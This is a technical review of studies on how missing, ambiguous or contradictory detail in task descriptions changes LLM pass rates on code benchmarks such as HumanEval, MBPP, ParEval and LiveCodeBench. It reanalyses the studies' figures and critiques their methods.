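The drop for incomplete descriptions combines model mistakes with failures caused by missing information. The letter-case item still contains everything needed, so a model that fails has made a mistake, unless the missing signature led it to choose inputs that the tests don't supply. Another variant shortens "get the n smallest items from a dataset" to "get items from a dataset", which a program can satisfy by returning any items. Only the mistakes show a weakness in the model, and the study does not separate the two kinds of failure. Separating them would require reading the failing programs and judging each one against the description the model received.

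If weak programming caused most of these failures, pass rates should fall less for better models. All seven models date from 2024 or earlier, with GPT-4 and Code Llama from 2023. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, ran the same three kinds of MBPP variant on more recent models, using 378 items with a larger test suite. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model that is no longer current, scored 79.7 percent on the originals, 39.1 on the incomplete variants, 44.0 on the ambiguous ones and 12.9 on the contradictory ones. These drops of 40.6, 35.7 and 66.8 points are larger than any that Larbi and colleagues found on MBPP, although the comparison is rough because the items and tests differ and the starting score is higher.

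Extra attempts helped little. With 25 tries per item, Sonnet 4.5 found a passing program for 47.6 percent of the incomplete descriptions, compared with 85.2 percent of the originals. This gap would be expected if even a skilled programmer often couldn't infer the missing requirement from the text, such as which items to select from a dataset.

Ambiguity is the defect where the drop can most fairly count against the models, provided that the intended reading is still a natural one. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, made that a condition. They call a requirement R ambiguous for code generation only if it has two plausible interpretations, I and I′, such that

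F_I(x) ≠ F_I′(x) for some input x

where F_I(x) is the output expected under interpretation I. Two readings that lead to the same behaviour don't count. In one of their HumanEval variants, the function must remove "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, it could return 1, 3, 5 by dropping every number that repeats, or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 by keeping one copy of each. Human curators checked each HumanEval variant to make sure that the original behaviour was still plausible and that at least one other reading led to a different program.

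With these variants, GPT-4's score on HumanEval fell from 72.7 percent by 3.7 to 12.6 points, depending on which of the four types of ambiguity was used, compared with a fall of 39 points in Larbi and colleagues' study. The largest fall was for vagueness, which Yang and colleagues define as the omission of necessary details, so it overlaps with incompleteness. One vague variant asks for the product of a number's digits, whereas the original asked for the product of only the odd digits. For 3526, the plain reading of the variant gives 180, but the tests require 15. The largest fall among the other three types was 8.8 points.

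The gap between 39 points and 9 probably has several causes. The two teams used different wording and different test suites. Some of the ambiguous HumanEval variants printed in *When Prompts Go Wrong* also lack the signature and the examples, and replace plain statements with metaphors. In one, the task is to find "a way to determine how much content" is in a piece of text, where the original task was to find its length. The study has no control in which GPT-4 paraphrased the same items without making them ambiguous, so the 39 points include any effect of the new style and the missing examples. Some of the drop may also come from losing familiar wording, since the team acknowledges that models may have seen the original tasks in training. In later work from the same group, Akli and colleagues argue that descriptions as short as those in HumanEval and MBPP may exaggerate sensitivity.

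In Yang and colleagues' results on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that draw on many software libraries, GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points under every type of ambiguity, while no other model lost more than about 10. Such a uniform loss in one model suggests a fault in how its programs were run or extracted. The paper's claim that ambiguity hurts advanced models most depends heavily on these figures.

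Even a careful ambiguity experiment counts one plausible reading of the task description as correct and the other as a failure. A drop of a few points in the pass rate therefore includes both real misreadings and reasonable choices that don't match the tests.

### Whether models notice the problem

Larbi and colleagues answer much of this well. Ambiguity, inconsistency and incompleteness are the most common faults that researchers report in real software requirements, and the reviewers found most of the variants natural. A human developer who received such a request would ask what it meant. On this view, a model fails if it writes a program without pointing out the problem, even if the program fits one reading of the description.

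Pass@1 cannot test that view, because a model that replied with a sensible question would score the same as one that wrote a bad program. The team therefore ran a separate test. They took 300 original descriptions and 300 damaged ones, 100 for each defect, and asked each model whether each description was clear or unclear. They scored the answers with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

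TP is the number of unclear descriptions the model classified as unclear, and TN is the number of clear ones it classified as clear. FP is the number of clear descriptions it classified as unclear, and FN is the number of unclear ones it classified as clear. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect classifier and about 0 for random guessing.

The models' MCC scores ranged from −0.06 to 0.47 on HumanEval and from −0.10 to 0.45 on MBPP. If a model is equally accurate on clear and unclear descriptions, and there are equal numbers of each, the MCC is twice its accuracy minus 1, so a score of 0.47 means that about 74 percent of its answers were right. The highest figure in the study was GPT-4's 0.55 on HumanEval, for identifying which of the three defects a damaged description had. Most models found contradictions easiest to identify and ambiguity hardest. When the models were asked to explain what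 was wrong, nearly all their explanations were unclear or irrelevant.

The classification test gives better evidence of a weakness than the drops in pass rate, but it counts every original description as clear, and some are not. Richter and Papadakis list twelve original MBPP items that are ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. One asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests require the largest integer. The classification test would mark a model wrong for correctly calling this description unclear. The paper also claims that humans, unlike the models, would notice the defects, but no human took the same test. The five reviewers knew which defect they were looking for.

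Yang and colleagues also asked models directly whether a description was ambiguous, and most flagged far too many. Claude 3.5 flagged 97 percent of the variants with an ambiguous word, but only 50.8 percent of the descriptions it flagged were variants. With equal numbers of originals and variants, it must also have flagged about 94 percent of the originals, so a developer would learn almost nothing from its warnings.

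Asking a model to judge a description is also different from seeing what it does when it has to write the program. *HumanEvalComm* (Wu and Fard, 2024) let models either write code or ask questions. An experienced software engineer put the same three defects into HumanEval by hand, and a second engineer reviewed the changes. Ambiguity alone often didn't make a question necessary, because the examples and the signature still settled the meaning, so they also added some incorrect information. They removed text from the incomplete versions until nobody could write the correct program without asking. The models still answered with code more than 60 percent of the time, and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT asked questions in fewer than 20 percent of cases. Failing to ask is clearly a weakness here, since the prompt offered that choice and the task required it. These models are also old, but *ClarifyCodeBench*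 (2026) gives newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a similar choice between writing code and asking one question.

Richter and Papadakis estimated how much asking clarifying questions could help. In their simulation, GPT-4.1-mini wrote up to ten programs for each description and asked a question only if the programs behaved differently. A language model that knew the intended behaviour answered in place of the user. After several rounds, the pass rate rose from 32.7 to 51.3 percent on incomplete MBPP descriptions and from 36.4 to 51.3 percent on ambiguous ones, compared with 75.8 percent on the original descriptions. On contradictory descriptions it rose only from 11.2 to 13.8 percent. For about half of these, all the programs behaved identically and were wrong from the start, so the system asked no questions.

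## Adding and removing detail in steps: PartialOrderEval

An experiment that compares an original description with one damaged version can show that missing information lowers the pass rate, but not how much information a model needs or whether the original had enough. A dose-response design, named after drug trials that compare several doses, tests a series of descriptions ranging from almost no detail to a great deal. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025), in *More Than a Score*, built such a series for each of 284 items and called the method PartialOrderEval. They wanted to know whether models that do well on HumanEval do worse on specialised benchmarks because the models lack the knowledge or because the descriptions lack detail.

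Their specialised benchmark was ParEval, which Nichols, Davis and colleagues created to test scientific and parallel programming in *Can Large Language Models Write Parallel Code?* (2024). A parallel program splits its work among many processors. ParEval has 60 problems, five for each of twelve types such as sorting and Fourier transforms. Each problem comes in seven versions, one for ordinary serial code and six for different parallel systems, for 420 items in total. The harness compares a program's output with that of a handwritten serial program. It also fails any program that doesn't use the requested parallel system, even if the output is right. GPT-4 solved about 76 percent of the serial items but only 37.8 percent of the parallel ones, and Nichols and colleagues concluded that models struggle to write parallel code.

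Zi and colleagues used HumanEval and two sets of 60 items from ParEval, one serial and one for OpenMP. In OpenMP, a programmer marks the parts of a program that several processor cores should share, often by adding just one line.

### Forty-one descriptions of each item

PartialOrderEval changes only the prose in the prompt. The imports, helper functions and signature stay the same. The shortest version has no prose at all. For the fullest version, GPT-4.1 wrote a step-by-step account of the reference solution. The other 39 versions are cut down from that account in three ways:

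- Qwen3-8B, a small language model, summarised it in at most 10, 25, 50, 75, 100, 150 and 200 words, which gives seven versions.
- Random sampling kept 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of its paragraphs, with four samples at each level.
- Masking removed a continuous block of 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent of its sentences, starting at four different places.

One ParEval item asks for the inverse Fourier transform of a list of complex numbers and supplies a function for the forward transform. The original prose is one sentence with a worked example. The full description has four steps: flip the sign of every imaginary part, apply the forward transform, flip the signs again and divide by the length of the list. The ten-word summary is "Use forward FFT with conjugation and scaling for inverse transform" (FFT is the fast Fourier transform, and conjugation means flipping the signs).

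A partial order is a ranking in which some pairs have an order and others have none. A 100-word summary ranks above a 50-word one, but neither can be ranked against a sample of paragraphs. Murr, Grainger and Gao (2023) ran an earlier, smaller experiment with the same structure in *Testing LLMs on Code Generation with Varying Levels of Prompt Specificity*. They gave older models 26 simple problems as a statement, as tests, or as both. The combined prompt contains the other two, neither of which contains the other. The models passed 222 of 315 checks with the statement, 231 with the tests and 228 with both, so the fullest prompt had no clear advantage.

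Zi and colleagues ask whether more detail ever lowers the pass rate. In the notation used for single items, if description d ranks below d′, is it always true that

E[Y_i(d)] ≤ E[Y_i(d′)]

where E[Y_i(d)] is the model's chance of passing item i with description d? They report that this generally holds for averages over each benchmark.

### The curves

Eight open models, four from the Qwen2.5-Coder series and four from Llama 3, wrote one program per description under greedy decoding. These are the pass rates of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, in percent:

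| Description | HumanEval | ParEval-OpenMP |
|---|---|---|
| Signature only | 28.0 | 48.3 |
| Summary of up to 200 words | 92.1 | 80.0 |
| Full description | 86.0 | 96.7 |
| Original | 86.6 | 66.7 |

On HumanEval, most of the gain comes early. The model reaches 79.9 percent with 50 words and 86.0 percent with 100. On ParEval, scores rise more slowly and are still rising at the end. On the serial items, the model scores 80.0 percent with the original, 86.7 with 75 words, 90.0 with 150 and 98.3 with the full description.

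The clearest exception to the rule that detail helps is the last step on HumanEval, where the score falls from 92.1 to 86.0 percent, a net loss of ten items. In the August 2025 preprint, Zi and colleagues suggested that very long prompts might overload the model. In the version published that December, they dropped this explanation and concluded instead that length alone does not reliably predict performance. The last step also switches from prompts written by Qwen3-8B to prompts written by GPT-4.1, so the difference in style may account for some of the fall. Akli and colleagues, who deleted one constraint at a time, also found items that passed only after the deletion.

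The method of shortening matters at least as much as the length of the result. Given a random 80 percent of the paragraphs, the model scored 74.7 percent on HumanEval, five points lower than with a 50-word summary. Random sampling can drop the main point, which a good summary keeps. It can also scramble the text. In the inverse-transform example, the 80 percent sample puts the explanation of step 1 under the heading for step 4. Some of the loss may therefore come from disorder rather than missing detail.

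### Which details helped

To see what the longer summaries added, Zi and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 label the kinds of information in every summary. Nearly all the summaries stated the goal, even those of ten words. Longer summaries were much more likely to include the core behaviour, the form of the input and output, the handling of edge cases and a breakdown into steps. Mentions of named algorithms and data structures increased less. The pass rate and all these kinds of detail rise together as the summaries get longer, so the link between any one kind and the pass rate is only a correlation. The team leaves removing one kind at a time to future work.

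In *Guidelines to Prompt Large Language Models for Code Generation*, Midolo, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026) started instead with items that a model had failed ten times out of ten. They showed the model its test errors until it wrote a passing program, then had it rewrite the description. They kept the new description if the model passed with it at least once in ten runs, and examined what had changed. Of the 627 descriptions they examined, 57 percent had gained algorithmic details, 44 percent a clearer input or output format, 24 percent more examples and 23 percent conditions on the result. Only 3 percent had gained more consistent variable names.

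"Algorithmic details" includes both information about what to compute and advice on how to compute it. For one item, the rewrite defined the Jacobsthal numbers, which the original had only named. For another, which asks whether a number has an even count of divisors, the rewrite recommended checking only up to the square root.

### What a low score means

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B scores 20 points lower on OpenMP than on HumanEval with the original descriptions, but 11 points higher with the full descriptions. The model and the tests are the same in both comparisons, so neither gap measures the model's ability alone. A benchmark's difficulty depends partly on how much detail its author put in the descriptions, and a low score does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the knowledge.

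The results with only a signature support this better than the top of the curve does, because they involve no added help. The model passed 29 of the 60 OpenMP items without any prose. This score is higher than on HumanEval, probably because ParEval's function names are informative (one is `sumOfMinimumElements`). If Zi and colleagues kept ParEval's rule against serial programs, all 29 programs used OpenMP even though the sentence requesting it had been removed. Something else in the prompt, such as an import line, presumably still indicated it. The model could evidently write a good deal of OpenMP code.

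Midolo and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The four models they tested had 2,369 persistent failures in total, and rewriting the description led to a pass in 690 of these (29 percent). In a score based on the original descriptions, all 690 would count as tasks the model couldn't do.

Missing detail is only part of the difficulty, because a weaker model can stay far behind a stronger one even when the descriptions improve. On the original OpenMP items, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model led the 1.5-billion one by 36.7 points. With 80 percent of the paragraphs of the full description, both models did better, but the lead was still 33.8 points.

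### When the description contains the solution

Added detail can shrink the set A(d) of admissible programs or make it easier to find a program in that set. For example, a new requirement that an empty list be returned unchanged shrinks the set. A recommendation to flip the signs before and after a Fourier transform makes an admissible program easier to find, and it leaves A(d) unchanged as long as it is only advice.

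Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such advice by itself in *Idea First, Code Later*. They added editorials, which are experts' explanations of the algorithm, to 83 programming contest problems whose statements already specified the task. The average pass rate of 19 models rose from 23.2 to 37.7 percent, and GPT-5's rose from 67.5 to 83.1 percent. When the models wrote their own editorials first, the average was 23.1 percent, so extra text without an expert's knowledge made no difference on average. Knowing the algorithm therefore raised the average pass rate by 14.5 points, even though the task was the same.

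PartialOrderEval's full descriptions are close to editorials. Zi and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to describe the reference function "as a hint for how to implement it". They made sure no description contained the complete code word for word, but the inverse-transform description contains the complete algorithm. Even its ten-word summary names the method, which the original does not. For that item, the curve shows how much a hint helps, because the original already stated what to compute.

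This weakens the answer to Zi and colleagues' original question, which was whether models fail because they lack knowledge or because the prompt lacks detail. A description of how to divide a calculation among processor cores supplies knowledge that a model might lack. A high score with that description shows that the model can turn a plan into OpenMP code, but not that it could have made the plan.

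Task descriptions can also leak information when nobody has rewritten them. SWE-bench's task descriptions are real GitHub issues, which report bugs or request changes. In SWE-bench Verified, a subset screened by people for quality, *SWE-Bench+* (2024) identified 37 items with the solution in the issue or its discussion thread. A weaker clue is much more common. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) examined 199 benchmark issues and found that 63 named a file that the reference solution changes. The rate was similar for comparable issues outside the benchmark (57 of 199), so developers probably just write this way. Shortening such an issue can remove both a requirement and a clue to the solution.

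### A target built into the top of the curve

Zi and colleagues also required each full description to give Qwen2.5-Coder-14B a pass rate of at least 0.8. They edited or regenerated the descriptions that fell short, 6 for the serial items and 19 for OpenMP, and then reported the same model's score with the revised descriptions.

On OpenMP, the model passed 40 items with the original descriptions and 58 with the full ones, a gain of 18 items, or 30 percentage points. The team had revised 19 of the full descriptions, so between 39 and 41 of the 58 passes came from unrevised ones. If the 19 revised items would have failed without revision, the model would have scored about the same as with the originals, and the whole gain would depend on the revisions. The serial result is more robust, because at least 53 of its 59 passes came from unrevised descriptions, compared with 48 passes for the originals.

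The paper mentions no such revisions for HumanEval, where 23 of the 164 items still failed with the full description. The difference between HumanEval's flat curve and ParEval's steep one therefore partly reflects how the items were prepared. The Llama models were not used in the selection but show similar trends, so the revisions did more than suit one model. They may still have added useful hints, which would help any model.

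### A cleaner ladder

One remedy is to start from text that people wrote before the experiment and only remove things. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *The Specification Gap*, did this with 51 tasks in which a model writes a whole Python class, a bundle of data and functions. Each of the four levels contains strictly less information than the one before, and the tests never change. These are the results for a single Claude Sonnet 4 agent:

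| What the description contains | Tests passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Full docstrings with worked examples | 88.6 |
| The same docstrings without the examples | 77.8 |
| Simplified docstrings, without edge cases or named data structures | 66.0 |
| Signatures only | 55.8 |

The top level is existing documentation that nobody tuned to this model or wrote from the solution for the experiment. The examples alone account for 10.8 points. The next step is harder to interpret because it removes edge cases and data structures together and also rewords the text. For instance, an instruction to add something to the `job_listings` list becomes "Publish positions". The figures are shares of tests passed, not pass@1, and the agent always saw the code that sets up the class's data. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) also starts from existing documentation, but it removes docstrings at random, so its middle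 level doesn't isolate any one kind of information.

A series of descriptions made only by removing text can't show whether the original left something out. To test that, someone would have to add requirements without looking at the reference solution, for instance by answering questions about what the program should do. Hints about the method would form a second series, so that a model could get complete requirements with no algorithm, or an algorithm with incomplete requirements. If any description needed revising, a model outside the comparison could check it.

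As in deletion experiments, each step would also need a control, here a text of similar length that adds no information. In an experiment with human participants, *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found fewer failures with more explicit specifications, and the number and length of people's prompts did not explain the difference. PartialOrderEval has no equivalent check, and its original descriptions are not part of its sequence of increasingly detailed prompts. For example, the full description of the inverse-transform task includes a method missing from the original prompt but omits the original's worked example, so neither contains the other.

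## The same edits on a sparse and a detailed benchmark

If a description states a requirement only once, deleting that statement removes the requirement completely. If a worked example or a second sentence also implies the requirement, a model may still recover it. To test whether such redundancy protects models, Akli and colleagues made the same three kinds of edit to HumanEval, where descriptions are short, and to LiveCodeBench, where they are long. Removing one requirement lowered the average pass rate by 11.8 points on HumanEval but only 0.9 on LiveCodeBench. The team concluded that robustness depends on the structure of the description and not on the model. Their counts of flips (items whose result changed) suggest that much of the difference between the benchmarks has another cause.

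### The benchmarks, the edits and the checks

The team used all 164 HumanEval items and 1,055 LiveCodeBench items, which they describe as the latest. The sixth release of LiveCodeBench has exactly 1,055 problems, dated from May 2023 to April 2025 according to *USA* (2026). The sample was therefore probably the whole release, including problems older than some of the models.

One of the three edits made the vocabulary vaguer, which could include renaming functions and inputs. Another removed one constraint, which could be a numerical bound, an ordering rule, a condition on the input or the treatment of an edge case. The third added formatting noise.

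The edits produced 3,651 variants, 487 for HumanEval and 3,164 for LiveCodeBench. Constraint removal was the least reliable edit, with compliance of 89 percent on HumanEval and 85 percent on LiveCodeBench. The judging model rated only 61 percent of the LiveCodeBench removals as natural, because deleting a constraint often left an oddly terse problem statement.

The human check probably included only about 11 LiveCodeBench removals, too few to tell 85 percent compliance from 97 percent. Its sample of 100 variants had about 11 for each combination of benchmark and edit, which suggests nine combinations, from three edits on three benchmarks. This fits a companion paper. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) reports the same HumanEval and LiveCodeBench scores and adds MBPP as a third benchmark.

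Eight of the ten models were open and had 7 to 34 billion parameters. The other two, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, were strong commercial models in 2025 but are no longer current. All ten used greedy decoding.

### The change in average scores

The table gives the original pass@1 in percent and the change in points after each edit. The average original scores are computed from the ten models' results.

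| Benchmark | Model | Original | Constraint removed | Vaguer vocabulary | Formatting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Average of ten | 73.1 | −11.8 | −7.1 | −1.5 |
| HumanEval | GPT-5-mini | 96.3 | −9.7 | −7.3 | −3.0 |
| HumanEval | Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7 | −9.7 | −6.7 | 0 |
| LiveCodeBench | Average of ten | 24.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5-mini | 52.5 | −4.0 | 0 | +0.7 |
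| LiveCodeBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 |

The paper reports −1.5 for formatting noise on HumanEval, but the ten changes in its table average −1.05, so typing errors did slightly less harm than the reported figure suggests.

On HumanEval, the two strongest models lost nearly as much as the others when a constraint was deleted from the task description, as one would expect if the constraint was necessary. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-5-mini lost 4.0 points, more than four times the average. The companion paper describes LiveCodeBench as nearly immune, with every change within 2 points, but its table includes the same 4.0-point loss.

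A low starting score also limits how far an edit can reduce it. StarCoder2-15B solved 65.9 percent of HumanEval but only 6.8 percent of LiveCodeBench, so no edit could have lowered its LiveCodeBench score by more than 6.8 points. (Removing the constraints raised it by 1.2 points.) Average changes in percentage points therefore make the detailed benchmark look less sensitive to edits than it may be.

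### Redundancy as an explanation

Akli and colleagues attribute the contrast to overlap between the parts of a LiveCodeBench description. If an edit removes a rule from the prose, the samples may still illustrate it. In the companion paper, they go further and suggest that a model can reconstruct the solution from the samples alone.

Their more direct evidence is attention weights, which set how much each earlier piece of text contributes to a model's next computation. For each original prompt, the team took the last layer's weights at the last token, averaged them over the layer's attention heads, and added them up for each part of the prompt. On HumanEval, 60 to 86 percent of the attention went to the task description. On LiveCodeBench, 30 to 50 percent went to the input and output format and the samples, which the edits mostly leave unchanged.

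This fits the explanation, but it is weak support. Part of the difference must come from the layout of the prompts, since LiveCodeBench has more text outside the description. By the last layer, the last token's computation also includes information from the whole prompt, passed through earlier layers, so the final weights don't show which region a model relied on. A more direct test would delete the samples from LiveCodeBench items and check whether removing a constraint then lowers the pass rate more. Examples can carry information, as Chacón Sartori's class-writing tasks showed. But many HumanEval items have examples too, and the constraint-removal variant of `intersperse` keeps its worked example.

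The edits may also have removed different kinds of information from the two benchmarks. In `intersperse`, the deletion removes the core of the task, which is where the new number goes. On LiveCodeBench, the rule often deletes a limit such as "1 ≤ C ≤ 10^9". Python integers have no maximum size, so a program that is correct with the limit is usually still correct without it, although a programmer might use the limit to decide how fast the program has to be. The set of admissible programs A(d′) is then almost the same as A(d). Such a deletion would remove little that a model needs, even if nothing else in the prompt repeated the limit.

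The team doesn't report how many of the 1,055 removals were of this kind, but they do break down the 27 items where removal turned a failure into a pass for at least two models. Twenty of these lost either a range of values (12) or a bound on size (8). Items that improved may be unrepresentative, since deleting a necessary rule is unlikely to help.

The proportion of text changed might also explain the difference, because one edited sentence is a smaller part of a long description. Akli and colleagues reject this explanation. They sorted the HumanEval vocabulary variants into five groups by distance from the original and found no relation between distance and the drop in pass rate. But this comparison covers only one benchmark and one kind of edit.

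### Hundreds of flips in both directions

The average changes on LiveCodeBench were near zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The table pools the team's counts over the ten models, which gives 1,640 results per edit on HumanEval and 10,550 on LiveCodeBench. The last two columns combine these counts with the original pass rates.

| Benchmark and edit | Fail to pass | Pass to fail | Original passes lost (%) | Original failures that became passes (%) |
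|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, vaguer vocabulary | 79 | 195 | 16 | 18 |
| HumanEval, constraint removed | 47 | 240 | 20 | 11 |
| LiveCodeBench, vaguer vocabulary | 411 | 430 | 17 | 5 |
| LiveCodeBench, constraint removed | 294 | 387 | 15 | 4 |

GPT-5-mini's vocabulary result is the neatest case of cancellation. Its LiveCodeBench score stayed at exactly 52.5 percent while 62 items went from fail to pass and 62 went the other way. (The flip table labels this model "GPT-4o-mini", but the counts match GPT-5-mini's scores.)

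Akli and colleagues report ratios of improvements to losses on LiveCodeBench of 0.99 for vocabulary and 0.89 for constraint removal, each averaged over ten models' separate ratios. Dividing the pooled counts gives 0.96 and 0.76. Averaging ratios exaggerates the improvements. A model with twice as many improvements as losses has a ratio of 2, and one with twice as many losses as improvements has a ratio of 0.5, so the two average 1.25 instead of 1. Averaging also gives StarCoder2-15B's ratio of 2.00 under constraint removal, based on 24 improvements and 12 losses, the same weight as GPT-5-mini's 0.62, based on 170 flips. On HumanEval, both methods give about 0.40 for vocabulary and 0.20 for constraint removal. Removing a constraint therefore caused more losses than improvements on LiveCodeBench as well, with about four losses for every three improvements.

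The column of lost passes is harder to reconcile with the redundancy explanation. If a detailed description protects a model, most programs that passed before the edit should still pass after it. But with the vocabulary edit, the models lost 16 percent of their passes on HumanEval and 17 percent on LiveCodeBench. With constraint removal, they lost 20 and 15 percent, a much smaller difference than the one between 11.8 and 0.9 points.

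The net changes differ so much mainly because the models start from different scores. If p is the original pass rate, b the share of passes that the edit breaks and g the share of failures that it fixes, then

net change = (1 − p) × g − p × b

For constraint removal on LiveCodeBench, p is 0.244, b is 0.150 and g is 0.037, so gains of 2.8 points nearly offset losses of 3.7. With HumanEval's p of 0.731 and the same b and g, the net change would be a loss of about 10 points. In practice b and g would differ on easier items, but the example illustrates that a benchmark on which models mostly fail can have a small net change even if its descriptions do not protect against the edits.

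Measured results for the two strongest models illustrate the same point. With constraints removed, GPT-5-mini lost 17 of its 158 passes on HumanEval (11 percent) and 105 of its 554 on LiveCodeBench (19 percent). Claude Sonnet 4 lost 12 percent of its passes on HumanEval and 13 percent on LiveCodeBench.

The redundancy explanation still has some support. LiveCodeBench items are harder, so more of the passes were probably narrow ones that any disturbance could undo. The paper contains a rough measure of that fragility, although its flip table leaves out formatting noise. A separate table on test coverage counts 1,001 improvements and 1,154 losses on LiveCodeBench. Subtracting the totals for vocabulary and constraint removal leaves 296 improvements and 338 losses. The difference of 42 matches the 0.4-point fall under formatting noise, so these are almost certainly the missing flips.

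Typing errors turned about 13 percent of passes on LiveCodeBench into failures, and deleting a constraint did so for 15 percent. Deleting a constraint therefore seems to have done little more harm than typing errors, as the redundancy explanation predicts, but the same would be true if the deleted limits were unimportant. Typing errors also produced slightly more improvements than constraint removal, 296 compared with 294, so the flips may not exceed what chance would produce.

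### Words and bounds that may mislead a model

The team took the improvements as evidence that some descriptions contain harmful cues. In their account, a word, variable name or numerical bound resembles something in a model's training data and triggers a memorised method that doesn't fit the problem. Removing the cue lets the model work from the problem's structure instead.

One example concerns a network of roads between cities. The task is to find the shortest distance one must travel to visit every city. The roads form a tree, meaning that there is exactly one route between any two cities. A traveller who visits every city and returns to the start must use each road twice. Ending somewhere else saves the return journey, and the largest possible saving is the longest route between any two cities, called the diameter. The answer is therefore

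2 × total length of the roads − diameter

In the sample, the roads have a total length of 9 and the diameter is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. The program written from the original description subtracted the longest single road, 4, instead of the diameter and got 14. After the edit deleted the line that limited road lengths to between 1 and 10^9, the model wrote a program that computed the diameter and passed.

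Akli and colleagues suggest that the bound, together with a note in the sample reading "Beware overflow", steered the model towards a formula that is right only for star-shaped networks, where every road leads to one hub. But the formula is wrong for those networks too. With a hub and two roads of lengths 3 and 4, the correct distance is 7, and subtracting the longest road gives 10. The two formulas agree only if there is a single road. It is hard to see why a model would have memorised this formula, or why a warning about large numbers would lead the model to use it. The overflow note also apparently stayed in the prompt, since the edit removed only the bound.

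In the second example, a man holds some of each country's money and can exchange it for the next country's at a fixed rate. The program must find the most he can end up with in the last country's currency. The exchanges have to run from the first country to the last, so that money received in one exchange is available for the next. The original program ran them in reverse order and got 3 instead of 5. The edit changed "countries" to "entities", "currency" to "resource" and "pay" to "give up", and the new program ran the exchanges in the right order.

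According to the team, the word "currency" suggested a backward pass because people in finance think of conversion chains in reverse. That is possible, but nobody tested it. One could restore only "currency" in the edited description, or replace only "pay" in the original. Running each version many times would show whether the word "currency" changes how often the model chooses the wrong order.

The team sorted the improvements by cause, one model for each edit. These are all the fail-to-pass flips on LiveCodeBench for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B under vaguer vocabulary (52) and for Claude Sonnet 4 under constraint removal (54):

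| Edit | Proposed cause of the improvement | Flips | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | New variable names block a memorised wrong solution | 14 | 27 |
| Vocabulary | General terms prompt a better standard method | 14 | 27 |
| Vocabulary | A new function name leads to a full rewrite | 7 | 13 |
| Vocabulary | Softer wording leaves the choice of method open | 5 | 10 |
| Vocabulary | A reworded input description corrects how the program reads its input | 5 | 10 |
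| Vocabulary | A reworded constraint is clearer | 4 | 8 |
| Vocabulary | Other, including chance | 3 | 6 |
| Removal | The constraint had prompted the wrong way of reading input | 21 | 39 |
| Removal | The constraint had prompted a wrong method | 19 | 35 |
| Removal | The bound had prompted a faulty optimisation | 9 | 17 |
| Removal | No identifiable cause | 4 | 7 |
| Removal | The constraint had prompted a memorised template | 1 | 2 |

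The paper describes this as an analysis of 47 problems that improved consistently, but the two tables cover every improvement by a single model. The 47 comes from a separate count. Under vaguer vocabulary, 69 items improved for at least two models, and 33 of these got worse for none. Under constraint removal, the numbers were 27 and 14. The 33 and 14 make 47 distinct problems if no item is in both groups. The paper also reports about three improvements for every loss on the consistent items, but the selection favoured a high ratio because an item needed at least two improvements to be included.

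Misread input was the largest cause under constraint removal. In these 21 cases, Claude Sonnet 4's algorithm was right with and without the constraint, but the original program failed because it misread the input. A contest program usually expects numbers separated by spaces, while the tests supplied lists in brackets. The harness may have caused this mismatch. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) explains that LeetCode problems normally come with starter code, a function header to complete, and that the harness passes the data straight to the function. Only the AtCoder and Codeforces problems require a program that reads text from standard input. The companion paper by Akli and colleagues lists standard input and output as the method for all 1,055 items. If that included the LeetCode problems, models had to work out how to read a bracketed list. With the usual starter code, most of these failures would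 disappear, as would the improvements attributed to deleting a constraint.

The team gives opposite explanations for the two largest causes under vocabulary. It says new variable names help by blocking a familiar solution, while general nouns help by prompting a familiar method. Either explanation can be made to fit a flip once the result is known. The team also looked for causes only among the improvements. If it had examined the 35 items on which the vocabulary edit made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fail, it might have found just as many renamed variables, in which case new names would not be linked to better programs.

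The simpler explanation that weak tests passed wrong programs seems unlikely. Akli and colleagues measured how much of each program the tests ran. The average was 91.2 percent of lines for the improved programs and 91.9 percent for the programs that passed before the edit and failed afterwards. Tests can run a line without checking everything it should do, but there is no sign that they were weaker for the improved programs. Akli and colleagues call the study exploratory and say that only controlled experiments could confirm the causes.

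### The effect of renaming functions

The team also ran HumanEval with paraphrased descriptions but the original function names, which separates the effect of the paraphrase from that of renaming. One row of the results is inconsistent. DeepSeek-Coder-33B scored 72.0 percent with the original, 73.2 with only the paraphrase and 68.3 with the full edit, so the paraphrase added 1.2 points and the renaming took away 4.9. The printed changes are −3.7, which is the effect of the full edit, and +1.2, which is the effect of the paraphrase but appears in the wrong column.

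With that row corrected, the average fall of 7.1 points consists of 3.9 from the paraphrase and 3.2 from the renaming. The team argues that renaming matters most for small models because it thinks they rely more on function names as cues to memorised solutions. Two of the three small models fit this pattern, but so does Claude Sonnet 4, one of the strongest models. It scored 96.3 percent when the paraphrase kept the function name, slightly above its original score, and 89.0 percent when the name changed as well. Dropped type annotations may also have contributed to these losses, but no variant tested their effect separately.

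Vaguer function names seem unlikely to make a model that solves nearly all of HumanEval fail 12 more items. Some names do carry information that the docstring lacks. But the tests also have to call the function, and the paper doesn't explain how they did so after it was renamed.

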